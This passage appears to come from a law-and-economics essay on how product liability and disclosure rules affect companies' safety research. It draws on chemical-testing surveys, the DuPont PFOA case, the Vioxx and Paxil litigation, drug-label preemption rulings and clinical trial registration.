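Suppose that a product costs nothing to make, that *h* is either 0 or 40 with equal probability, and that customers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The best price is (100 − *h*)/2, and profit per potential customer is (100 − *h*)²/400. That profit is 25 if customers expect no harm, 16 if they expect 20 and 9 if they expect 40. With mandatory disclosure, a company that studies its product earns 17 on average and one that doesn't earns 16, so the study is worth only 1. If disclosure is voluntary and two in five companies run a study, customers expect 25 of harm from a silent company, whose profit is about 14.1. A study has an even chance of raising that profit to 25, so it is worth about 5.5.

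A company gains more from studying its own product because it can hide a bad result, and because customers would count its silence against it even if it never did the study. A silent company still keeps some of its customers' trust because they can't tell whether it never studied the product or is hiding a bad result.

But more research is not always better. In this example, perfect information about the product is worth only 2 to society, so companies free to stay silent would spend too much looking for good news. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure may be better overall. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell had used a different model and concluded more firmly that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable.

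Polinsky and Shavell find that the same results hold under negligence, because companies that take due care owe nothing and customers still bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability, customers expect full compensation, so they don't care what the company discloses and the two disclosure rules are equivalent. But if customers can protect themselves and the law denies compensation to careless users, strict liability gives a company a reason to publish bad news. Alder, for instance, would gain by telling its users to take breaks if that prevented injuries it would otherwise have to pay for.

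Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out a major benefit of research, which is that it can lead to a safer product. They assume that a company chooses its level of care before it learns *h*, so a study can only inform customers. They also assume that every victim is a customer, but a chatbot may endanger a user's neighbor, who buys nothing and so has no effect on sales.

The model also omits harm that has already happened, which gives companies another reason to dislike a duty to publish. Suppose the strictly liable company considers a study halfway through its product's life. If it can keep the results private, and victims remain as unlikely as before to trace the harm, studying and fixing the danger costs it 3 + 0.2 × (15 + 55*a*), or 6 + 11*a*. That is cheaper than ignorance if *a* is above two-thirds. If it has to publish, studying costs 17 and is cheaper only if *a* is above 0.85. Between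 those values, a duty to publish would stop the company from studying the danger. Before launch, that range is much narrower, from one-third to 0.4. These figures ignore punitive damages for concealment, which would make secrecy less attractive.

Regulators could avoid the problem by requiring companies to do the research as well as publish it, but they would have to know which research to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

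### Reputation, competitors and the ability to pay

The worked example omits reputation, which could make ignorance expensive even where the law doesn't. If customers abandon any company whose product has hurt people, and this costs the company another 50, then under liability for known risks only, ignorance costs 0.2 × 50*a*, or 10*a*, instead of nothing. The company will study the product if *a* is above 0.6, as long as fixing it quietly avoids the scandal. If customers punish a company just as much for announcing that it found a danger, the study loses its advantage. Customers also can't blame a company for harm that nobody has traced to it.

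Competitors' research can discourage or encourage a company's own. Dana imagines two companies selling nearly identical sunscreens. If one finds that its product is harmful, the other will probably have to withdraw its own or add a warning, but will have saved the cost of the study. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other. When products are merely similar, a competitor's published research makes it more likely that somebody will also trace the harm from this company's product. If enough competitors published to raise *a* from 0.2 to 0.5, studying would become cheaper than not studying under both strict liability and the ordinary "should have known" rule. Competitors have to publish for this to happen, because a private study adds nothing to what outsiders know.

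The example also assumes that the company can pay for all the harm it causes. Economists call the failure of this assumption the *judgment-proof problem*. If the company has assets of only 30 and no insurance, ignorance costs it at most 0.2 × 30 = 6, even if every victim is certain to win. That is no more than studying would cost under "should have known," and less than the 8 that studying would cost under strict liability. With assets of 50, the company would study only if *a* were above 0.6 under "should have known," or above 0.8 under strict liability.

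A start-up may be unable to pay for the harm an ordinary product causes, and even the largest developer could be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Better tracing of harm to a company strengthens its incentive to investigate only up to the value of what it could lose. The compulsory insurance that Weil suggests could restore some of the incentive beyond that point, if the insurer could afford to pay claims and charged more to companies that had not investigated.

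## What chemical manufacturers left untested

Harms from industrial chemicals are slow and hard to trace, which is close to the situation in which Dana's model predicts ignorance. If liability discourages research anywhere, it should do so here. Wagner's argument implies that manufacturers will test for immediate harms more often than for cancer and other slow harms. The information-forcing argument implies that they will at least test the most worrying chemicals most, because the duty in *Borel* grows with the danger.

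### How much testing existed

Wagner's figure of four-fifths comes from a survey that the National Research Council published in 1984. As the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* explains, the council listed about 53,500 substances in seven categories, drew a random sample of 675, and then took a closer look at 100 that had at least a minimum of toxicity data. For each of the 100, the National Academies committee decided which tests its uses called for and compared the reports of those tests with standard protocols. Wagner reproduces the resulting estimates:

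| Category | No toxicity information | Enough for at least a partial health assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% | 36% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 38% | 34% |
| Food additives | 46% | 19% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% | 16% |
| Industrial chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 78% | 11% |
| Industrial chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 76% | 12% |
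| Industrial chemicals, volume unknown | 82% | 10% |

The right-hand column depends on only 10 to 20 substances per category, so its figures are rough. The committee could not find enough data to fully assess any industrial chemical.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a nonprofit, repeated the exercise 13 years later in *Toxic Ignorance* (Roe, Pease and colleagues, 1997). EDF sampled 100 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year and that regulators had already singled out for attention. It counted a chemical as tested if the public record met the health requirements of an international screening standard, which covers six kinds of data, including short-term poisoning, repeated doses, genetic damage and effects on reproduction. Seventy-one of the chemicals failed. The failure rate among all high-volume chemicals was probably higher, because regulators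 had already shown an interest in the ones EDF sampled.

In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked at nearly all the high-volume chemicals, about 2,800, instead of a sample. It also defined basic data more broadly, replacing some of the health tests with data on a chemical's effects on wildlife and what happens to it in the environment. According to EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*, 43 percent of the chemicals had no public data on any of six basic questions, and 7 percent had data on all six.

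All three surveys left out studies that manufacturers had kept private. When Roe and colleagues asked Dow and DuPont to check the scores of 17 of their own chemicals, the companies agreed with the scores for 15, and one of the two disagreements was over private studies. The industry's trade association reached a very different total from EPA's, concluding that 47 percent of the chemicals it studied had a full set of screening data (Lin 2010, *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*).

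### Which tests were missing

The testing of EDF's 100 chemicals fits the pattern Wagner's argument predicts. More than 90 percent had been tested for short-term poisoning, but over half had never had a test lasting more than a year. 63 percent had never been tested for cancer, and 67 percent had never been tested for damage to the nervous system.

Cost could also explain why companies skipped tests for slow harms. The National Research Council found that the tests they skipped most often were the long, difficult and complex ones. In the mid-1990s, a cancer test on animals cost $2 million to $4 million, while the simplest screening cost a few thousand dollars. A cheap test for a slow harm would help separate the effect of cost from that of liability. Laboratory tests for genetic damage, which give an early hint that a chemical may cause cancer, come close, and most of the chemicals EDF examined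 had been through one. Companies, or whoever did the testing, were therefore willing to look for slow harms when the test was cheap. Wagner could answer that such a test also creates little legal risk, because judges seldom accept it as proof that a chemical made a person ill.

The information-forcing argument fits this evidence less well. The council's committee used each chemical's physical and chemical properties to judge how much concern it deserved, and found no relation between that level of concern and how much the chemical had been tested. Manufacturers also tested high-volume chemicals no more than low-volume ones, although more people are likely to come into contact with high-volume chemicals. By then, American law had included a duty to test for years, and *Borel* was more than a decade old.

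Regulation made a much more visible difference. Drugs and pesticides, which had the longest history of compulsory testing, were the best-tested categories. Like other chemical companies, their makers could be sued, so the threat of lawsuits can't explain why they tested more.

### A duty to report but not to look

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is the main federal law on most industrial chemicals. Section 8(e) of the act requires a company to tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. This duty depends entirely on actual knowledge. It doesn't require the company to look for such information, so a company that never tests its product can't violate it.

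Lin argues that section 8(e) discourages voluntary testing, because a bad result must go to a regulator and may reach plaintiffs' lawyers. In Polinsky and Shavell's model of this situation, a duty to disclose without a duty to investigate makes research less attractive. But many companies did study their chemicals and illegally withheld the results. They turned over about 11,000 studies when EPA offered reduced penalties.

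DuPont is the best-known case. It made Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, using PFOA, a synthetic chemical that lasts for years in the human body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told DuPont that PFOA appeared to cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont then looked at seven births among women who worked in its Teflon division. Two of the babies had eye or facial defects, and blood samples showed that PFOA had passed from a mother to her fetus. By 1984 DuPont also knew that the chemical had reached local drinking water. In 1991 its scientists set an internal safety limit of one part per billion. The company measured about three times that much in one district's water but did not tell the residents or EPA.

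The findings came out because Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying, sued DuPont in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, came across PFOA in documents DuPont handed over in discovery and sent what he had learned to EPA in 2001. EPA charged DuPont with violating section 8(e), and in 2005 the company settled for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

People who had drunk the water still had to prove that PFOA causes disease. When DuPont settled their class action, it agreed to pay for a study by three independent epidemiologists and not to dispute that PFOA can cause any disease they linked to it. By 2012, using data on about 69,000 people, the panel had found probable links to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. About 3,500 people pursued claims for those conditions. In early 2017, after juries had awarded punitive damages in two cases, DuPont and its former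 subsidiary Chemours settled the rest for $671 million.

DuPont promptly investigated a warning in 1981, then kept the answer to itself for two decades. Its files later proved that it had notice, but the proof of causation came mostly from the panel's work, which DuPont would probably never have commissioned on its own. That fits Wagner's account of what companies avoid. DuPont learned something useful from a small study of its own workers, whereas a large study of its neighbors would have given the neighbors' lawyers much more information.

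But DuPont also had a reason for secrecy besides liability, since a regulator who saw the results might have restricted a chemical that DuPont needed for a very profitable product. And the public knows of the case only because a farmer sued, so it is weak evidence of how many other companies hid the hazards they found and how many fixed them.

### Asking manufacturers for data

In the summer of 1997, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) asked the heads of the 100 largest American chemical companies to finish basic health screening of their high-volume chemicals by 2000. Four months later, eleven had agreed and six had expressly declined, according to EDF's *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse* (1997). EDF published both lists in *USA Today*.

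A request from the government did better. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and two trade associations launched the High Production Volume Challenge, which asked companies to "sponsor" chemicals by publishing a basic set of data on each and filling any gaps. Chemicals without a sponsor might face compulsory testing. Companies eventually sponsored about nine in ten of the chemicals still eligible, often through consortia that shared the work. The industry expected the testing to cost $500 million to $700 million, according to EDF's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*.

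Companies said much of that testing was unnecessary. EPA counted about 11,600 existing studies in sponsors' submissions through July 2004, and 59 percent of them had never been public. Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than one in ten of the required pieces of data. Where no study existed, they often estimated a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals.

In 1997 Wagner considered whether manufacturers were testing in secret and thought it unlikely to be widespread, because courts had punished companies caught with damaging research. The 6,800 unpublished studies cast doubt on that view. The Challenge suggests that the earlier surveys had combined research nobody had done with research nobody had published. It supports a weaker claim, that companies are more reluctant to publish than to study. However, the studies may have been mostly short and cheap, and a company could release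 a reassuring result without much fear of lawsuits. The 6,800 studies therefore don't show that manufacturers had looked hard for harms that are slow to appear.

The Challenge also missed its deadline. *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison 2007), EDF's final review of the program, found that only 40 percent of the original 2,782 chemicals had final data sets two and a half years after the deadline. EPA or EDF had raised significant concerns about most of the initial submissions. No company had sponsored 265 of the chemicals, and EPA had ordered tests on just 16 of those. Hundreds of other chemicals had meanwhile passed a million pounds a year, and companies had sponsored only 40 percent of the eligible ones through an industry-run follow-up program, cooperating much less than they had when EPA was asking.

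### Requiring it

EPA had ordered so few tests because the 1976 act made it hard to do so. To require testing of a chemical already on the market, the agency first had to show that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that large quantities would reach people or the environment. Roe and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because the agency needed data before it could require companies to produce data. Issuing a single testing rule could take two to ten years, and in three decades EPA required tests on fewer than 200 chemicals. Companies had to notify EPA before making a new chemical but did not have to test it, and Lin reports that only 15 percent of the notices included health or safety test results.

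The tests that EPA did obtain were useful. By 1991, EPA had evaluated the results for 13 chemicals and judged three of them harmful, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. One of the three, used mainly to make nylon, affected an estimated 839,000 workers.

Congress amended the act in 2016. EPA can now require tests by issuing an order, without a lengthy rulemaking, and in many cases it no longer has to show a possible risk first. It must also rule on each new chemical's safety before anyone may manufacture it. But the amendments did not set standard tests that every new chemical must pass, and section 8(e) still requires companies only to report risks, not to investigate them.

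The European Union went further with REACH, a regulation in force since 2007 that makes safety data a condition of sale. A company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a substance a year must register it with information on its hazards, and the required tests become longer and more expensive at 10, 100 and 1,000 tons. Companies that register the same substance must share their animal studies and split the cost, so none can wait for a competitor to pay. By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances, several times the number the American program was meant to cover.

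Registration does not guarantee thorough testing. Under REACH, as under the Challenge, companies relied heavily on old studies and on comparisons with similar chemicals. Regulators found serious gaps in many of the files they checked, and in 2020 the EU raised the minimum share they must check from 5 percent to 20 percent. Even so, a company must now have some data on an ordinary industrial chemical to sell it legally in quantity in Europe, whereas companies in the United States could sell most such chemicals without any.

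### How much of the gap liability explains

Cost alone is a poor explanation for the missing screening tests, because manufacturers could afford them but had little to gain from them. In 1993, Monsanto and its trade association objected to tests on four chemicals that EPA put at $200,000 to $328,000 each. The agency calculated that the yearly cost would be less than 0.1 percent of each chemical's sales. Wagner estimates that basic screening of every untested chemical would have cost a little over $100 million, less than half the average cost of developing one new drug.

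Manufacturers left chemicals untested partly because customers didn't ask for tests. The council found more testing of substances that people swallow or put on their skin. Regulation doesn't fully explain this, because American law did not then require companies to test cosmetics before selling them, yet a smaller share of cosmetic ingredients than of industrial chemicals had no toxicity data. Free-riding by competitors probably mattered too. None of the surveys compared how well chemicals with one manufacturer and chemicals with ten were tested, which would have been a simple way to check.

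As evidence of liability's own effect, Wagner offers data on 43 chemicals whose releases companies must report under a federal right-to-know law. She chose them from chemicals on which EPA had little toxicity information. Patents mentioned a typical chemical ten to a thousand times for every toxicity study of it, and the number of patents had almost no relation to the number of long-term animal studies (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match). She concludes that companies were investing far more in new uses for these chemicals than in their safety. Universities and research institutes, not manufacturers, had produced 95 percent of the human studies whose authors she could trace.

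Wagner's most striking result is a correlation of 0.94 between the number of epidemiological studies of a chemical and the number of published court decisions about injuries from it. If research brings lawsuits, a company has good reason to avoid it. But the result depends heavily on a few chemicals with many studies, and about three-quarters of the 43 chemicals had none. Chromium had 24 studies and 19 decisions. Three forms of xylene, a solvent, are counted as separate chemicals, each with the same 16 studies and 14 decisions. Without chromium and the xylenes, the correlation in Wagner's published figures falls to about 0.56.

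It is also uncertain whether research leads to lawsuits or the reverse. Lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, increased after a 1979 study suggested a link to birth defects, but they then attracted more researchers to the subject. By the time scientists concluded that the drug was at most a weak cause of birth defects, the manufacturer had withdrawn it. Wagner also found no correlation between court decisions and long-term animal studies, a result she calls puzzling. Her theory depends more on that correlation than on the other one, because most manufacturers failed to do animal studies. If those studies don't lead to lawsuits, manufacturers have little reason to skip them for fear of being sued.

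Europe provides a rough comparison, since its companies faced far fewer injury suits and nothing like American discovery. In 1999, before REACH, the European Chemicals Bureau found a full basic set of public data for only 14 percent of the EU's high-volume chemicals and no data for another 21 percent. These results are somewhat better than the American ones, partly because EU law had required manufacturers to submit whatever data they already held. A large gap can evidently exist without American tort law. However, many companies sold the same chemicals in both markets, and a study done in Europe could still help a plaintiff in an American lawsuit.

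Liability may well have worsened the lack of testing, and it plainly did not fix it. A better estimate would require comparing chemicals, companies or states that differed in liability but were otherwise alike. American law allows few such comparisons. Courts in every state have long required plaintiffs to supply scientific evidence of causation, so researchers cannot check whether manufacturers tested more in a state without that rule.

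## What liability adds to mandatory drug trials

Drug makers can't avoid studying their products' risks as freely as chemical manufacturers could. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug only after its maker has tested it on people, usually a few thousand. Trials of that size reveal common side effects but can miss rare or slow ones. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the trial rules out only rates above one in a thousand, by the same 3/*p* formula that applies to animal tests. A trial can also miss a small increase in an ordinary illness such as heart disease, because some patients would have had heart attacks anyway.

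For a long time, drug makers had wide discretion after FDA approval over whether to run more trials, publish the results or ask for a stronger warning on the label. These choices affect their liability. Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues explain in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (2014) that American courts seldom hold a drug maker liable for a drug's design, since it can't reformulate the drug to remove the side effects. Instead, the courts ask whether the company told doctors about the side effects it should have known about.

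### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Hoping to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, it ran a trial called VIGOR, which assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. The Vioxx patients had fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.5 percent had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen patients. Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, and published them that November.

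Nobody in VIGOR took a placebo, so the trial could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck preferred the second explanation. A large placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart risk could have settled the question, but Merck never ran one. Scientists urged the FDA to ask for more safety testing, as *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts, but the agency asked only for precautions on the label, which appeared in April 2002.

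The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to learn whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, which could have given the drug a new market. In the trial, 2,586 patients took Vioxx or a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among the Vioxx patients and 26 among those on placebo. The difference became statistically significant only after 18 months of treatment, according to *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, so a short trial would have missed it. Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, about a week after the trial's safety monitors recommended stopping. By then doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, according to *Author's Reply* (Kravitz, 2006).

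Wagner's argument explains part of this. Merck did not run the one trial that would have answered the question directly, and it kept selling a drug that brought in about $2.5 billion a year. But those sales were reason enough to avoid bad news, even if no patient could have sued. Merck also gave thousands of people a placebo for up to three years while outside experts reviewed their heart attacks, which a company determined not to know is unlikely to have done. It had also planned to combine the heart data from APPROVe with data from two other placebo-controlled trials.

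Patients had begun suing Merck in 2001, but most of the lawsuits followed the withdrawal. In August 2005, a Texas jury awarded a widow more than $250 million. Helland and colleagues report that Texas's cap on punitive damages would have limited her to $26 million at most, and an appeals court later overturned the award. Merck won most of the cases that went to trial. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits.

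Many of the victims would have had trouble proving causation even with Merck's own trials. If a drug multiplies the risk of an illness by *R*, the share of cases among its users that it caused is roughly

(*R* − 1)/*R*.

In APPROVe, *R* was 1.92, which gives 48 percent, just short of "more likely than not." In VIGOR it was 2.37 for cardiovascular events as a group, which gives 58 percent, assuming that naproxen did not protect the heart. In 2011 the Texas Supreme Court threw out another Vioxx verdict because the family lacked two sound studies showing that the drug at least doubled the risk. A company's research can thus provide most of the evidence on causation and still leave individual patients unable to win. The same research can also make tens of thousands of claims plausible enough to settle.

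### What the Vioxx lawsuits revealed

The lawsuits brought out studies and messages that Merck had kept to itself. In April 2001, its analysts combined two trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems and counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had both consulted for plaintiffs, published this analysis in 2008 from documents Merck had handed over in discovery. They found that Merck had not promptly given the analysis to the FDA. The company had sent the agency a different analysis, which left out deaths after patients stopped taking the drug and made the difference in deaths look smaller.

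The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain* describes a 2009 analysis by Harlan Krumholz, who had testified for patients. The analysis used data that litigation had made available and showed that comparing Vioxx with placebo could have revealed the danger as early as 2001. Plaintiffs would use such evidence to argue that Merck should have known. Merck rejected these accusations. *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006) called any suggestion that the company had acted improperly "simply false."

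Some disclosures credited to lawsuits were first made elsewhere. In early 2001, the FDA posted the full count of heart attacks in the VIGOR trial of Vioxx, and scientists used the agency's figures to question the drug's safety long before anyone took Merck to trial. Readers of the VIGOR paper learned in December 2005 that it had omitted three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. The lawsuits added a memo showing that some of the paper's authors had known about those heart attacks before they finished revising it. The memo is evidence of notice, but it gave doctors little information about the drug that wasn't already in the FDA's files.

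Discovery also came too late to protect patients, because nearly everything it revealed about Vioxx reached the public after Merck had stopped selling the drug. If the lawsuits did any good before 2004, they did so by making Merck expect to pay for failing to investigate risks, and that expectation is hard to observe.

### Paxil

The FDA approved the antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine) for adults in 1992. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug to patients of any age, and many gave Paxil to children. Between 1994 and 2001, the company now called GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) ran three placebo-controlled trials on depressed children and teenagers, known as 329 (275 patients), 377 (286 patients) and 701 (206 patients). Paxil did not beat the placebo in any of them on the main measures the researchers had chosen in advance.

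By early 2004, GSK had published only trial 329, in a 2001 article that emphasized other measures and called Paxil effective. The company was reluctant to publicize the failures because it was worried about sales, not lawsuits. In a 1998 internal document, staff wrote that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work in adolescents.

Paxil's danger to children came to light because a regulator asked about GSK's trial data. Under a 1997 law, companies that tested drugs on children at the FDA's request could earn six extra months without generic competition. When GSK submitted its Paxil trials in 2002 to earn this extension, an FDA reviewer noticed that the company had recorded suicidal behavior as "emotional lability," and the agency asked for more detail. In June 2003, after GSK had reexamined its records, British regulators told doctors not to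 give the drug to depressed patients under 18. The FDA gave similar advice nine days later, saying that suicidal thoughts and attempts appeared to be about three times as common on Paxil as on a placebo.

On June 2, 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud, accusing it of misleading doctors by publicizing the favorable results and concealing the rest. GSK settled in August without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $2.5 million, far less than the $55 million the state estimated it had earned in 2002 from prescriptions for young people with mood disorders. It also agreed to post in a public online register summaries of all its drug trials completed since late December 2000.

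In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague combined 42 trials of Avandia, GSK's diabetes drug, many of which they found only in the register. They estimated that Avandia raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 percent. Sales collapsed, and thousands of patients sued before scientists had agreed on the risk. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a reanalysis of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks. Results that GSK had been forced to publish had let outsiders raise the attribution probability for one of its products. Other companies could reasonably have concluded that publication was dangerous even for a drug that might be safe.

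### Injury suits, fraud suits and regulators

Families had also sued over injuries from Paxil. In 2001 a Wyoming jury ordered the company to pay $6.4 million in the case of a man who had killed three relatives and himself after two days on the drug. An expert for the surviving relatives had read the company's unpublished studies to prepare for the trial, but court confidentiality rules kept most of that material from other patients. Plaintiffs' lawyers may agree to secrecy to get evidence for their clients or a better settlement.

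New York had different aims than injury plaintiffs and an easier case. It only had to prove that GSK had deceived people, without finding an injured child or showing that Paxil had caused harm. The state could also demand changes to the company's future conduct as part of the settlement, whereas injury suits mostly end in payments. Tort liability therefore did little to bring about the register. The suit also didn't reveal the danger to children, because regulators had warned doctors a year earlier.

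But a law against fraud, like the duty to report chemical hazards, gives a company no reason to look for hazards. GSK would have had nothing to hide if it had never tested Paxil on children. By contrast, the six extra months of protection from generics rewarded companies for testing.

Antidepressant trials suggest that companies would hide bad results even without the threat of injury suits. In a 2008 study, Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the medical literature. Companies published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made them look positive. These trials had failed to show that a drug worked, which seldom gives a patient grounds to sue. If drug makers hide disappointing results as readily as dangerous ones, fear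 of liability can't be their main reason.

### *Levine*, *Mensing* and the duty to update a label

In the 2000s, drug makers argued that FDA approval of a label should protect them from failure-to-warn suits under *preemption*, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. This defense succeeded for a time in at least one Paxil case. Tricia Mason, who was 23, killed herself in March 2003, two days after she started taking the drug. Her parents sued, but a trial court dismissed their claims in 2008 because the warning they wanted conflicted with the FDA-approved label.

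In March 2009, the Supreme Court held in *Wyeth v. Levine* that federal law generally does not block such suits. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug the wrong way. The Court reasoned that a brand-name manufacturer may strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, and so remains responsible for its label. Judge Evans, whose appeals court revived the Masons' case in 2010, called *Levine* a "sea change." The Washington Legal Foundation's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2008) presents the opposing view that juries who second-guess the FDA's labels undermine its decisions and encourage excessive warnings.

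A manufacturer can still escape liability for omitting a warning if the FDA would have rejected it. In a 2019 case about Merck's bone drug Fosamax, the Supreme Court explained that the company must show that it fully informed the agency of the reasons for the warning and that the agency refused to approve it. This gives a brand-name company a reason to send the FDA unfavorable data, because it gets no protection for data it withheld.

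In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), by contrast, the Court ruled five to four that patients can't sue makers of generic drugs for failure to warn. The Constitutional Accountability Center explains that a generic must carry the same label as the brand-name drug, so its maker could not obey both federal law and a state court that demanded a stronger warning. Whether an injured patient can sue may therefore depend on which version the pharmacist dispensed.

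*Mensing* matters most for older drugs. In 2010, the median drug to receive a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, had been on the market for a decade, by the agency's count. By that age many drugs have lost most of their sales to generics. Zieve, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, told Congress that 45 percent of generics had no brand-name version still on sale. For those drugs, nobody who can be sued for an inadequate warning is responsible for keeping the label up to date. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers revise their own labels, partly to restore their incentive to monitor safety. It withdrew the proposal in December 2017, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Massachusetts's highest court has since allowed people injured by a generic to sue the brand-name company, but only if it intentionally failed to update the label, which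 again makes liability depend on what the company knew.

These rulings would make a good natural experiment. A researcher could count safety studies and requests for stronger warnings before and after 2011, and compare drugs that still had a brand-name seller with drugs that had only generic ones. No published study appears to have used *Levine* or *Mensing* in this way.

### What the statistical studies measure

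The best-known study of liability and research, by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They estimated each company's liability from its insurance costs relative to its sales. At the average level in their sample, liability was associated with about 15 percent more spending on product research and development. At very high levels, it was associated with less spending. The eleven industries with the highest liability included the one that made asbestos goods. Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, finds the increase plausible because companies may spend more to make their products safer.

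The data do not show how much of the extra money went to safety. Viscusi acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate, and worries more that very high liability harms new products. Insurance costs are also a poor measure for drug makers, which usually pay product claims themselves, as Helland and colleagues point out.

Helland and colleagues studied prescriptions for 1,227 drugs from 1997 to 2007. During that time, six states began to cap punitive damages in product liability cases and two stopped doing so. The researchers compared changes in prescribing in those states with changes elsewhere. Greater liability for drug companies raised prescriptions by more than 20 percent where doctors faced full malpractice liability, but had no significant effect where the law limited doctors' liability. Their explanation is that plaintiffs often let a doctor off lightly in exchange for testimony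 against the manufacturer, so prescribing is less risky for a doctor when the manufacturer is a more attractive target for a lawsuit.

This finding is about doctors, and the study's design could not have shown much about companies' research. A company studies a drug once for the whole country, so a cap on damages in Ohio gives it little reason to change its research.

Medical devices provide the closest evidence on safety research. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading manufacturers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending mass litigation over one kind of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of that kind. Its applications recovered around the second year after the litigation ended. Companies may have delayed partly because lawyers warn that a jury could treat a redesign as proof that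 the original was defective.

The same companies did not cut back on invention. Galasso and Luo searched about 114,000 patents for words such as "safe" and "failure," and found that companies filed more safety-related patents in the disputed field while the litigation lasted, both in absolute terms and as a share of their patents there. This fits the information-forcing argument and is the opposite of what one would expect from Wagner's. But patents record solutions, and a company whose device is already in court has a strong reason to look for a fix. It may still avoid looking for dangers that nobody has noticed.

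Galasso and Luo also found evidence on disclosure. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 kinds of device send some reports of malfunctions and injuries to a nonpublic database, which received 5.8 million of them. Public reports about a company's device made mass litigation more likely, but hidden reports made no difference. Both the company and the FDA knew about the hidden reports, so publicity, not the company's knowledge, seems to have attracted lawsuits. The two kinds of report aren't fully comparable, because the FDA's rules kept deaths and some serious injuries out of the hidden database. Still, the finding supports the prediction that liability discourages publishing more than it discourages private study.

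Researchers could also study a change in device manufacturers' exposure to liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law injury suits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, an immunity that Dana treats as a model for liability relief. Litigation over those devices fell. In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) found that approvals then rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones, so manufacturers do respond to liability.

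These studies count research spending, patents, prescriptions and new products, none of which directly measures safety research. Nobody has yet counted the follow-up studies that companies ran, or decided against, when their liability changed.

### Trial registration

Trial registration weakens a company's control over what outsiders learn. A sponsor enters a trial in a public database before anyone knows the result, so it can't later pretend that a disappointing trial never took place. Scientists and plaintiffs' lawyers can use the database to learn which trials' results to ask for.

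Congress ordered such a database in 1997, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but the law covered only serious diseases and many companies neglected it. In September 2004, weeks after GSK's settlement, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would no longer publish unregistered trials. Companies wanted their good results in those journals, and the database grew from 13,153 trials to 22,714 between May and October 2005.

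A 2007 law greatly broadened the duty. Sponsors must register most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must generally post the results within a year of collecting the main data, though they can delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product. Since 2017 the rules have also required results for products that never win approval. The fine for a violation was originally up to $10,000 a day.

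Compliance has been poor. Of 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and probably fell under the law, sponsors reported 13 percent on time and 38 percent by September 2013. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford later checked 4,209 trials due under the stricter rules and found that sponsors had posted 41 percent on time and 64 percent overall. The FDA had not yet fined anyone. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, although companies have more to fear from product liability suits. Carelessness and weak enforcement therefore explain much of the missing data.

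Companies have nevertheless become more likely to publish bad results accurately. Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison for four newer antidepressants and found that companies had accurately published 7 of 15 unsuccessful trials, compared with 3 of 36 for the older drugs. Registration is a likely reason, though journals and the public had also become more suspicious.

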